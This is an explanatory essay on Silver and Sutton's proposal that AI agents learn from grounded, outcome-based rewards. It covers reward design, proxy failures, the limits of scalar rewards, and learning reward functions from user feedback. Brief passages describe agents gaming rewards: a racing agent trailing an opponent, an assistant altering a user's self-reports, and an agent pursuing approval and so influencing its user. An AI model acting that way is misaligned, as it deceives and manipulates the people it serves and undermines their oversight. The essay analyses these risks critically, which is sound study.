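# Grounded rewards as a source of AI values in the "era of experience" proposal

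## Rewards from consequences instead of human judgement

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that AI agents (programs that act over time rather than answer single questions) should learn mainly by acting and measuring what happens. A health assistant would learn from its user's heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a business agent from profit. The chatbots of the preceding years learned first by predicting text that people had written and then, to a large extent, by producing answers that people rated highly. Changing what an agent learns from may also change what it ends up pursuing, so the proposal matters for the values of AI systems as well as their abilities.

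David Silver and Richard Sutton both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. Sutton invented several of its main methods and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Silver, his former student, worked at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play Go better than any human.

### How a reinforcement learning agent works

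A fitness assistant on a phone might give its user one recommendation a week. Before each recommendation, it receives an *observation*, which consists of the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The recommendation is its *action*. A week later it receives a *reward*, a single number such as the drop in resting heart rate in beats per minute. The *reward function* is the rule that calculates this number from the readings.

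An agent that looked only to the next reward would never recommend anything unpleasant. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that hard training would raise the user's resting heart rate by 2 beats in the first week, through tiredness, then lower it by 1 in the second week and by 7 in the third. Gentle walks would lower it by 3 in the first week and have no further effect. With γ at 0.9, the hard plan is worth −2 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.81 × 7) = 4.57 and the walks are worth 3, so the agent does better to recommend hard training. With γ at 0.5, the hard plan is worth only 0.25, so the agent does better to recommend walks, even though the user's body would respond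 in the same way. Silver and Sutton want agents that will accept a step with no immediate benefit, or even a harmful one, for a larger total later, and that requires a discount factor close to 1.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes the policy to increase the return. But most of the return arrives late. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained the standard remedy for this delay with a chess example. A *value function* predicts the long-term outcome from the current position. When the player captures a piece, the prediction rises, and that rise reinforces the capture long before the game ends.

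The fitness assistant can learn in the same way. Suppose its value function initially predicted a return of 4. After the first hard week, the reward is −2 and the predicted return for the weeks ahead is 7.3. Multiplying 7.3 by 0.9 and adding the −2 gives 4.57, which is 0.57 higher than the original prediction. The learning algorithm therefore makes the assistant more likely to recommend hard training in future, despite the bad week. This method is called *temporal difference learning*. "Value" here means predicted reward and has no moral sense.

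Sutton's textbook agent has two more parts. Perception builds up the agent's picture of its current situation, and a *world model* predicts what will follow from an action and learns from everything the agent observes. Sutton told Patel that the reward is "a small, crucial part" of that model.

### Three training signals

The same piece of fitness advice could come out of three quite different kinds of training.

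In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of mostly human-written text. The right answer at each step is whatever the author wrote. When asked about fitness, a model trained only this way gives the advice that a fitness article would probably contain.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate the model's outputs or pick the better of two. Because people can't rate every output, developers usually train a second network to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. The model then shifts towards outputs that raters approve of. RLHF is real reinforcement learning, with a policy and a reward, but if the model gives exercise advice, for example, the reward measures an opinion of the advice before anyone has followed it.

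With a reward from outcomes, somebody has. The user follows the advice, or ignores it, and the reward comes from the readings that follow.

Sutton has a low opinion of pretraining. He told Patel that a language model learns from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", and that because the model has no goal in the world, there is no fact about whether what it said was right. Patel objected that predicting the next word is a goal, and that the model is corrected when its prediction is wrong. Sutton replied that the next word is the model's own action, so predicting it doesn't predict how the world will respond.

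Patel's other, stronger objection is that a model trained on internet text gets some answers right from the start, so rewards have something to reinforce. Sutton agreed that in principle one can begin with human knowledge and add learning later, but said that in practice researchers who do this get attached to the human knowledge and lose to those who don't. His claim is about researchers' habits, so even if it was true in the past, it may not hold over the next decade.

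### Why Silver and Sutton want to move past human data

In their chapter, Silver and Sutton first argue that most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be, and that progress from imitation alone was slowing. Human data also can't include theorems and technologies that nobody has produced yet. An agent's own experience has neither limit, because a better agent gets into new situations and so generates new data.

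Silver and Sutton also argue that if the reward is an expert's rating, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They describe the result as "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. In chess, for example, a human scoring AlphaZero's moves one at a time might well have marked down its sacrifices. Sutton, who plays chess, remarked to Patel on how readily AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position and then waits.

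"Impenetrable" is too strong, though, because recognising a good answer is often easier than inventing one. A rater can approve a recipe they could never have written. The argument also works best against human data *in isolation*, Silver and Sutton's own phrase. It does not count against a model that starts from text and then learns from checked results, and they cite one such model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the change had already begun.

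They expect the agents of the new era to have four features:

- **Streams.** An agent would learn over months or years, where a chatbot of the time handled short conversations and carried little from one to the next. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and diet through a whole winter and adjust its guidance to the trend.
- **Actions and observations.** Text to and from a user would be one channel among several. Agents would also run code, operate computers, read environmental sensors or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.
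- **Rewards.** These would come from what happens in the environment after the agent acts.
- **Planning.** Agents would reason about the effects of their own actions, and perhaps in forms unlike human language, since human reasoning brings old errors along with it. A health assistant might use its world model to predict what a gym and a health podcast would each do to the user's heart rate, and then recommend one.

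The proposal's account of planning was more a forecast than a description of existing systems. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said the ability the field still lacks is learning a model of the world and then planning with it. Javed, a former student of Sutton's, narrowed the claim by saying that some systems predict the next second or millisecond, but none plans with abstractions it found for itself.

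Rewards matter most for an agent's values, and the rest of the proposal depends on a distinction Silver and Sutton draw between two kinds. An expert who reads a cake recipe and scores it is making a *human prejudgement*, a rating of an action before its consequences are known. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a *grounded reward*. Both signals come from a person, but the second is grounded because it comes after the action's consequences. A grounded reward can be purely subjective, and the chapter's other examples include how tired a user feels after exercise and how much a headache hurts.

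The distinction between prejudging an answer and reporting its result is less clear in some cases than in the kitchen example. A user who taps "thumbs up" on reading a piece of medical advice is prejudging it, but a user who does so a month later is reporting a result. The consequence of a joke is the reader's reaction, so an immediate rating is already grounded. Some of the feedback that companies collect from chatbot users was therefore already grounded in this sense, and some won't be unless someone later asks how things turned out.

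### Whether one reward is enough

Silver and Sutton list more than twenty signals that could serve as rewards, including cost, error rates, hunger, productivity, profit, exam results, likes, income, pleasure and pain, and energy consumption. A science agent's rewards might be based on carbon dioxide readings or on the simulated tensile strength of a new material, so "the environment" need not be the physical world.

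In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, hypothesised that maximising a single numerical reward could, with enough optimisation, produce a generally intelligent agent. They argued that pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated environment requires many skills. A squirrel whose only reward is nuts, for example, has to see, climb, remember where it buried them and get past the obstacles people put on bird feeders. The hypothesis also allows for environments that contain people and rewards that come from their feedback.

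The main objection to "enough" is that learning could take too long. A single number carries very little information, and if it arrives rarely, an agent may need an impossible amount of experience before it gains any skill. Patel raised a version of this with Sutton, asking whether such a narrow signal could teach an agent everything a new employee picks up in the first weeks of a job. Sutton answered that the agent learns from all its sensations, and that the reward is only one of them. This is a good reply about learning speed, but it also shrinks the role of the reward, since the agent now gets most of its knowledge from observations and uses the reward for direction.

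The hypothesis also gives no reason to choose one reward over another. An agent that maximised profit in a rich enough world might learn language, planning and diplomacy, but it would use all of them to make profit. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton told Patel. His examples were winning for a chess program, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general.

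Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed reward is a problem for a general assistant. It gives the agent one fixed aim, but people want to steer an assistant towards whatever they need. An agent built to lower heart rates does not help a user learn Spanish, and it may serve even a fitness enthusiast poorly after an injury. Building a separate agent for every signal would give up the generality that made language models useful. Silver and Sutton instead propose a reward function that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal, then adjusts to the user's feedback.

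### What AlphaProof shows

The most impressive evidence in the chapter is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a training set-up for AlphaProof that closely matches the textbook agent. The situation is a set of facts already proved plus the current goal. The actions are proof tactics, which are standard moves such as simplifying an expression. The reward is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it is not.

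According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. To give it enough problems to practise on, a separate network translated ordinary mathematical problems into the formal language Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million. For an especially hard problem, the system could also generate variants and train on them before returning to the original.

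At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) reported that their joint score reached silver-medal level. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* with Silver as the last author, describes the full method.

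This shows what learning from outcomes can do when the check is exact. Lean immediately accepts or rejects a proof, using little computation, and a false proof cannot earn the reward unless the checker has a bug. The fitness assistant has none of these advantages. At one reward a week, collecting a hundred million rewards would take nearly two million users a year, and colds, holidays and poor sleep would affect every reading. Sutton made a similar distinction when Patel brought up Olympiad results, saying that mathematics is computation and closer to standard planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". Much ordinary work also lacks an exact check, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes problems with no clear right or wrong answer as perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning.

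AlphaProof's proof-writing network was a pretrained language model, which its developers fine-tuned on mathematics and code before reinforcement learning began. The system therefore supports the claim that an agent can far surpass its human examples by learning from outcomes, but it is weak evidence that an agent could do without those examples.

### Silver and Sutton in 2026

Silver is now testing that stronger claim at Ineffable Intelligence, the London company he launched after leaving Google DeepMind in January 2026. By April it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Sequoia Capital, one of the lead investors, summarized the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders,"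 hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that by September the company had hired six more "cofounders", four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that pretraining is fine and that the mistake is to stop learning afterwards. Oak Lab and Ineffable also seem to differ over where experience should come from. Sequoia describes Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it". Sutton considers any simulation of the world "microscopic" beside the real one, and Javed would have agents build their own simulators from their own experience.

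## How a measured quantity becomes a reward

In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a user tells an agent, "improve my fitness". A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and its readings from the environment, and returns a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. Turning the request into that number requires several decisions, each of which affects what the agent learns to do.

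### From the wish to the reading

The user's wish is vague. Someone who asks to get fitter may want to run ten kilometres, lose weight, stop feeling tired by mid-afternoon or satisfy a doctor. The assistant has to choose one or more of these aims and a deadline. It can also miss conditions the user never mentioned, such as having time left for the children.

Even when a person's wish is clear, no instrument can directly measure the concept it names. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a concept a *construct*, a term from social science. Their examples include socioeconomic status and a teacher's effectiveness. Fitness is also a construct. People infer it from things they can observe, and the inference depends on whether they take fitness to include endurance, strength, balance or quick recovery. Jacobs and Wallach argue that if people understand a construct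 in several ways, one measure is unlikely to capture them all, so whoever builds the measure should at least say which meaning it follows. A 75-year-old who is afraid of falling and a 25-year-old training for a race can both ask for fitness but need different rewards.

The designer then picks indicators. Heart rate, sleep and steps are easy to track, but none of them measures strength or balance, so an agent that learns from them has little reason to suggest lifting weights. Indicators can also change for reasons unrelated to the goal. Beta blockers, a common type of heart drug, lower resting heart rate even in people who don't exercise. Sometimes a gap between the indicators and the goal appears only after the agent has trained. Mathewson (2024) describes in *The Reward Problem* how Sony's developers rewarded a racing agent for its progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough,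 the agent learned to follow it and make progress without risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking.

Sensors add their own errors, and Jacobs and Wallach use height to show which errors matter most. If someone measures a person many times with a ruler, some readings will be slightly high and others slightly low, and their average will approach the true height. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging does not remove the exaggeration. A wristband that counted arm swings would make the same kind of lasting error for a parent who pushes a pram for an hour with both hands on the bar. More data would not correct it, and the agent would learn that walks with the pram are worthless.

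Finally, software reduces the readings to a single figure for the week or month. Somebody has to choose the period, the averaging method, and a rule for nights when the user left the band on its charger. These choices can do real harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling month that began when the person applied. A worker who received one month's wage of £1,000 on 30 March and the next on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefit, even though the system had recorded both payments correctly.

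### The weights and the time horizon

The assistant now has three numbers and needs one. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine them:

Reward = w₁ × (steps ÷ 10,000) + w₂ × (sleep hours ÷ 8) + w₃ × (60 ÷ resting heart rate)

The divisors put different units on a similar scale, so a user who walks 10,000 steps, sleeps 8 hours and has a resting heart rate of 60 scores 1 on each part. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. Suppose the assistant can recommend either of two plans, with these invented daily averages:

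| | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12,000 | 6 hours | 60 | 1.025 | 0.89 |
| Plan B | 7,000 | 8 hours | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

From the same data, the agent learns to recommend plan A if steps have the largest weight and plan B if sleep does.

The weights effectively set an exchange rate between steps and sleep. Plan A gives the user 5,000 more steps a day than plan B but two hours less sleep, which is 2,500 extra steps for each hour lost. If steps have a weight of 0.5 and sleep 0.3, an hour of sleep is worth only 750 steps, so plan A scores higher. If steps have a weight of 0.2 and sleep 0.6, an hour is worth 3,750 steps, so plan B scores higher. Medical research could help set the rate for a user who wanted only to live longer. It can't settle the rate for a user who also enjoys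 walking or hates being drowsy at work, because the rate then depends on what that person cares about.

Choosing the divisors also requires judgement. If a developer took 5,000 steps as the standard and kept the weights that favour sleep, plan A would again score higher, by 1.13 to 1.08. Adding the parts together is another judgement, because a sum lets enough of one thing make up for any loss of another. With the weights that favour steps, 6,000 extra steps make up for a night without any sleep.

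Experts often set such weights partly by intuition. According to Mathewson, when OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, its developers added up many signals from the game, weighting each by how important they thought it was and by what worked in practice. An agent rewarded only for winning and losing learned about ten times more slowly. The developers could check their weights against matches won, but a fitness assistant has no comparable final score. The neural network in Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't have three separate weights that anyone could inspect, but whenever it scores one plan above another, it still implies a trade-off between the signals. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), an essay replying to them, objects that their chapter never explains which signal should prevail when two conflict.

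Choosing the period over which to add up rewards raises the same difficulty. Suppose the weights still favour steps, but after four weeks of short nights the user on plan A is too tired to walk more than 5,500 steps a day. Plan A's weekly reward falls from 1.025 to 0.7, while plan B's stays at 0.85. Plan A is ahead by 4.1 to 3.4 over the first four weeks, but plan B is ahead by 10.2 to 9.7 over twelve. The discount factor can also reverse the choice, as it did between hard training and gentle walks. Plan A has the higher discounted reward at a factor of 0.8, and plan B has the higher one at 0.9. Choosing between those factors means deciding how much the user's later tiredness should matter today.

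### Four kinds of grounded signal

The signals on Silver and Sutton's long list fall into four rough kinds, and each tends to fail in its own way.

*Exact checkers* are programs that apply a fixed rule, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or the scoring of a board game. They almost never misapply the rule, so problems usually lie in the rule itself or in the input. For example, a proof checker will accept a sound proof of a mistranslated theorem. Mathewson notes that even determining the winner in Go required a choice, because human rule sets disagree in rare cases and AlphaGo's developers had to adopt one that a computer could apply.

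*Physical sensors* measure things like heart rate, electrical power or carbon dioxide. A good sensor's reading is hard to dispute, but the quantity it measures may be only loosely related to the goal.

*Institutional numbers*, such as exam marks and profit, exist only because an organisation produces them under rules it can change. Profit depends on accounting conventions, and an exam mark depends on what the examiners chose to ask. Some of these numbers are also erratic. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model that estimates teachers' effectiveness from pupils' test results. An agent that learned from such a score could draw opposite lessons from much the same teaching.

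*People's reports* cover taste, tiredness, pain and satisfaction. For a user who wants to feel less tired, a report of tiredness is about as close to the goal as a signal can get. But people forget and exaggerate, and an agent that talks to its user might change what the user reports without making them any less tired.

All four kinds can be grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. Grounding ensures that events in the world affect the measurement, so if the user abandons a training plan within a week, the step count will show it. But even an accurate measurement of real events can fail to reflect what the person wants.

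### When health cost stood in for health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The help is meant for patients with the greatest health needs. The developer used each patient's medical costs in the coming year as the measure of need, since sick people usually cost more to treat.

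The software made predictions and did not learn by trial and error, but its developer, like a reward designer, had to choose a quantity to stand for a goal. Cost, the first signal on Silver and Sutton's list, measures money actually spent.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the risk score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by about $1,801 a year in these records. The researchers suggest reasons that include transport, the demands of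 work and child care, and distrust of doctors. When they simulated removing the gap in health between Black and White patients at the selection threshold, the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each target was defensible, and each predictor did reasonably well at forecasting the outcomes it had not trained on. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of target.

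Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, but this did little to correct the bias. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulated random draw from patients with similar scores. Changing what the software predicted did far more. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

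Researchers disagree about whether ordinary testing would have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later paper, calls the case a "proxy failure" and argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a mismatch that validity checks can expose, because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. The answer depends on what the tester compares. Testing predicted cost against actual cost finds nothing wrong, because the two match. The gap appears when the scores are compared with diagnoses and blood tests, but only if somebody has collected those results and thinks to look. A fitness assistant would need the same kind of outside check, such as an occasional endurance test that plays no part in its reward.

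### What a single number can express

Even with better indicators and weights, the reward is still a single number, which researchers call a *scalar*. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. This is a claim about what goals are, separate from the "Reward is enough" hypothesis about how intelligence arises.

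Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when it is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories. They then prove that a reward function and a discount can represent those preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

- **Completeness.** Of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
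- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two different futures multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

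The factor in the last condition is the discount. If all five hold, the value u of an experience t followed by a history h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

so the reward r and the discount γ both come from the preferences. The discount can also vary from one experience to another, and Bowling and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a fixed one cannot capture every preference that people might consider rational.

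Ordinary requests can break these conditions. Suppose a user wants as many steps as possible, provided that sleep averages at least 7 hours. The user prefers a steady plan with 8,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep to a strenuous plan with 12,000 steps and 6.5 hours, because the strenuous plan falls short on sleep. Then suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and a restful plan with 5,000 steps and 8 hours. Tossing between steady and restful averages 6,500 steps and 7.5 hours, while tossing between strenuous and restful averages 8,500 steps and 7.25 hours. Both meet the sleep limit, so the user should now prefer the toss that includes the strenuous plan. No reward can reproduce this reversal, because the expected reward of a coin toss is the average of the two plans' rewards. If the steady plan has a higher reward than the strenuous one, the toss that includes it also has a higher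 expected reward. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits of this type break independence. A developer can approximate the limit with a large penalty for lost sleep, but enough extra steps could still outweigh the penalty.

Goals that depend on the past cause a different problem. A standard reward function is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by such a reward. In one example, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but must then always move that way. A fitness version would be to exercise either always in the morning or always in the evening. If both habits earn the highest possible reward, a morning session must be worth as much as an evening one on any given day, so a user who switches back and forth earns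 just as much. The usual fix is to include the time of yesterday's session in the agent's representation of the current situation.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a fully described environment or reports that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem for a general assistant because its designers can't describe every user's life in advance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to goals that have several objectives, involve caution about risk, or concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

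In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to the "Reward is enough" paper, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises. A middle plan between A and B might have 9,000 steps, 6.8 hours of sleep and the same heart rate. It offers more sleep than plan A and more steps than plan B, and many people would choose it, but no set of weights ranks it first. Plan A scores higher whenever the weight on sleep is less than three times the weight on steps, and plan B scores higher whenever the weight on sleep is more than one and a third times the weight on steps. Every set of weights meets at least one of these conditions.

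This weakness comes from using a weighted sum, not from using a single number. If the reward is instead the lower of the user's step score and sleep score, the middle plan scores highest, with 0.85 against 0.75 for plan A and 0.7 for plan B. A neural network can learn a rule like that. Vamplew and colleagues' example of a strict priority is harder to handle. If any gain in safety, however small, outranks any amount of speed, no single number can represent the ranking.

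Their more practical argument is for keeping the scores separate and choosing the trade-off later. An agent that has learned about steps and sleep separately can adapt almost at once when its user's priorities change, whereas an agent that has learned only the combined reward has to learn again. The first agent can also show which trade-off led to a bad recommendation. Silver and Sutton's agent would fall between these two, because it would train on one number but observe heart rate, sleep and steps individually.

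Separate scores would also help with completeness, perhaps the least realistic of the five conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a scalar reward can encode only goals under which any two options can be compared. A user may have no settled view on how many evenings with friends a lower heart rate is worth. A scalar reward function gives each plan a number anyway, and the agent trains on it as if the user had already decided. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent with separate scores could notice when it is unsure which trade-off people want, and let them decide.

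## How human feedback is meant to adjust the reward function

Under Silver and Sutton's proposal, users would report how satisfied they were, and those reports would fine-tune the neural network that calculates the reward, so that it combined the signals better. Users wouldn't have to choose the weights for steps and sleep themselves. In a podcast interview, Silver gave the example of a system that begins by improving someone's resting heart rate, learns from feedback that the person also cares about anxiety, and adds anxiety to the mix of signals.

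### Two nested problems

Silver and Sutton describe the arrangement as *bi-level optimisation*, which means that one optimisation problem contains another. Let φ (phi) stand for all the adjustable numbers in the reward network, such as the three weights in the fitness example, and let r_φ be the reward function they produce. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning:

π_φ = the policy π that maximises the expected value of r_φ(1) + γ r_φ(2) + γ² r_φ(3) + …

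The outer problem is to find the numbers whose policy people like best:

φ* = the φ that maximises expected user feedback on the behaviour of π_φ

In the simplest version, the agent trains only on heart rate, sleep and steps in the inner problem. The user's feedback affects the agent only when the outer process changes φ.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer a different reading, in which user feedback is the agent's one overall reward and r_φ is an *intrinsic reward*, an internal signal that the agent builds to help it earn good feedback. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, doubts that the two descriptions are equivalent. The difference matters for the agent's motives. An agent that trains only on r_φ may come to pursue sleep and steps, much as animals pursue food without thinking about passing on their genes, whereas one whose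 overall reward is feedback may come to pursue the user's approval, which would give it a reason to influence the user.

### One update for an exhausted user

Suppose the fitness assistant still has weights of 0.5 on steps, 0.3 on sleep and 0.2 on heart rate. These favour plan A, which has more steps, over plan B, which has more sleep. After a month on plan A, the user reports exhaustion and gives the week 3 out of 10. An earlier week on plan B got 8. (These ratings, like the other figures in this example, are invented.)

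Plan A leads plan B by 0.175 in reward. The agent still experiments a little, and the probability that it recommends plan A depends on the lead:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead ÷ 0.1))

At the current weights this is 85%, so the expected rating is about 3.7.

The outer process calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that rating. Adding 0.01 to the weight on steps would increase plan A's lead by 0.005, so the agent would recommend plan A slightly more often and the expected rating would fall by about 0.03. Adding 0.01 to the weight on sleep would reduce the lead by 0.0025 and raise the expected rating by about 0.016. The outer process therefore lowers the weight on steps and raises the weight on sleep by half as much. One moderate update takes the weight on steps to 0.34 and the weight on sleep to 0.38. Plan A still scores higher, by 0.89 to 0.82, but the probability of recommending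 it drops to 68%, and a second update lowers it to 28%. Between updates, the agent retrains on the new reward without further input from the user.

The calculation depends on the rating of 8 from the earlier week on plan B. Without it, the rating of 3 would have shown that something was wrong but not how to fix it. The calculation also depends on the agent's experiments. If the agent always recommended the higher-scoring plan, a tiny change in the weights would usually change neither the recommendation nor the rating, so the outer process would have no information about which way to adjust the weights.

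A rating also leaves out the reason for it. The user may be exhausted because of the plan or because of a new baby. *Experience Is More Than Reward* criticizes scalar rewards in general on these grounds, since a failed test, an error message and a colleague's explanation can all come from the same event but teach different things. Silver and Sutton's network could in principle use the user's explanation, because it takes conversations as input, but they don't describe how it would learn to interpret one.

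### Where the method comes from

The idea of using one goal to select the reward for another process goes back at least to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009). The paper starts from evolution, which favours animals that reproduce but gives them rewards for other things, such as eating. It defines an *optimal reward function* as the one that produces the highest average fitness when a particular agent learns from it across a range of environments. Fitness can be any score of the agent's whole history, so it could be a measure of a user's satisfaction.

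In one of their experiments, a simulated creature lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for each time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one included a small penalty for thirst and produced more fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the creature didn't eat often enough.

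In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of the creature's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded the creature for opening boxes, so it had already practised opening them when the food appeared. The best reward for a goal can therefore look different from the goal. For example, a reward for going to bed on time might help a user run ten kilometres. This means a developer can't judge a learned reward function just by checking whether it resembles what the user asked for.

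Trying out thousands of reward functions is possible in a simulation. A user who gave each of the 3,240 a single week would need 62 years. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with the kind of calculation used in the fitness example. Their agent first changes its policy to earn more of the game score plus a learned intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward then changes in the direction that would have made the new policy earn a higher game score. The calculation multiplies two effects:

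effect of φ on score = (effect of the policy on score) × (effect of φ on the policy)

On 15 Atari games, with 50 million time steps per run, agents using the learned reward did better than a standard agent in every game, and by more than ten per cent in nine. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers reported its best results from a search over settings but left the standard agent at its defaults. They also trained simulated robots on the learned reward alone, using the real task reward only to adjust it, which is closer to what Silver and Sutton propose. This worked about as well as using both rewards on three of the five robot tasks, worse on one and better on another.

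*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outer process can correct for a bad reward. In one task, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 500. The researchers added a misleading reward for copying a policy known to be poor. An agent trained on the sum of this and the real reward averaged 9.04, while their bi-level method, which uses the outer process, averaged 475.5. When the extra reward was helpful, the bi-level method scored only slightly lower than simple addition, 487.2 against 498.9. In a grid task with a distracting bonus on the centre square, the method learned to penalise visits to that square, and the agent went to the goal instead of circling the bonus.

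These results support Silver and Sutton's claim that top-level feedback can correct a bad lower-level signal. But the top-level signals in these experiments were correct by definition, and a computer could supply them as often as the researchers liked. Gupta and colleagues also assume that the inner agent finishes learning under each reward function before the outer process evaluates its policy. A user with a fitness goal would often be rating an agent that was still learning.

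### What 52 ratings can settle

A user who rates the assistant once a week provides 52 ratings a year, while a sensor that takes one reading a minute provides 525,600 readings, or about 10,000 for every rating. Silver and Sutton regard this ratio as an advantage, because a little human data would direct a great deal of learning. However, the assistant can learn from the sensor readings how the user's body responds to a plan, but not how much walking the user would give up for another hour of sleep.

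If the reward has only three weights that add up to one, only two have to be learned, and a year of ratings may be enough, though noise is still a problem. Suppose ratings vary by about 2 points from week to week for reasons such as work and the weather. If the user spent 26 weeks on each of two plans, their average ratings would have to differ by about 1.1 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. With ten plans and about five weeks on each, the difference would have to be about 2.5 points, and the user's health and priorities might change in the meantime.

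A realistic reward network would have many more numbers to set. Byrnes imagines one that chooses coefficients for 100 signals, from body mass index to a company's profits. In the simplest case, each rating gives one equation, so 52 ratings would leave at least 48 independent ways to change the coefficients without contradicting any rating, even if the ratings were perfectly accurate. For example, if the user drank the same amount of alcohol every week, the ratings could not show how much weight alcohol should get in the reward function.

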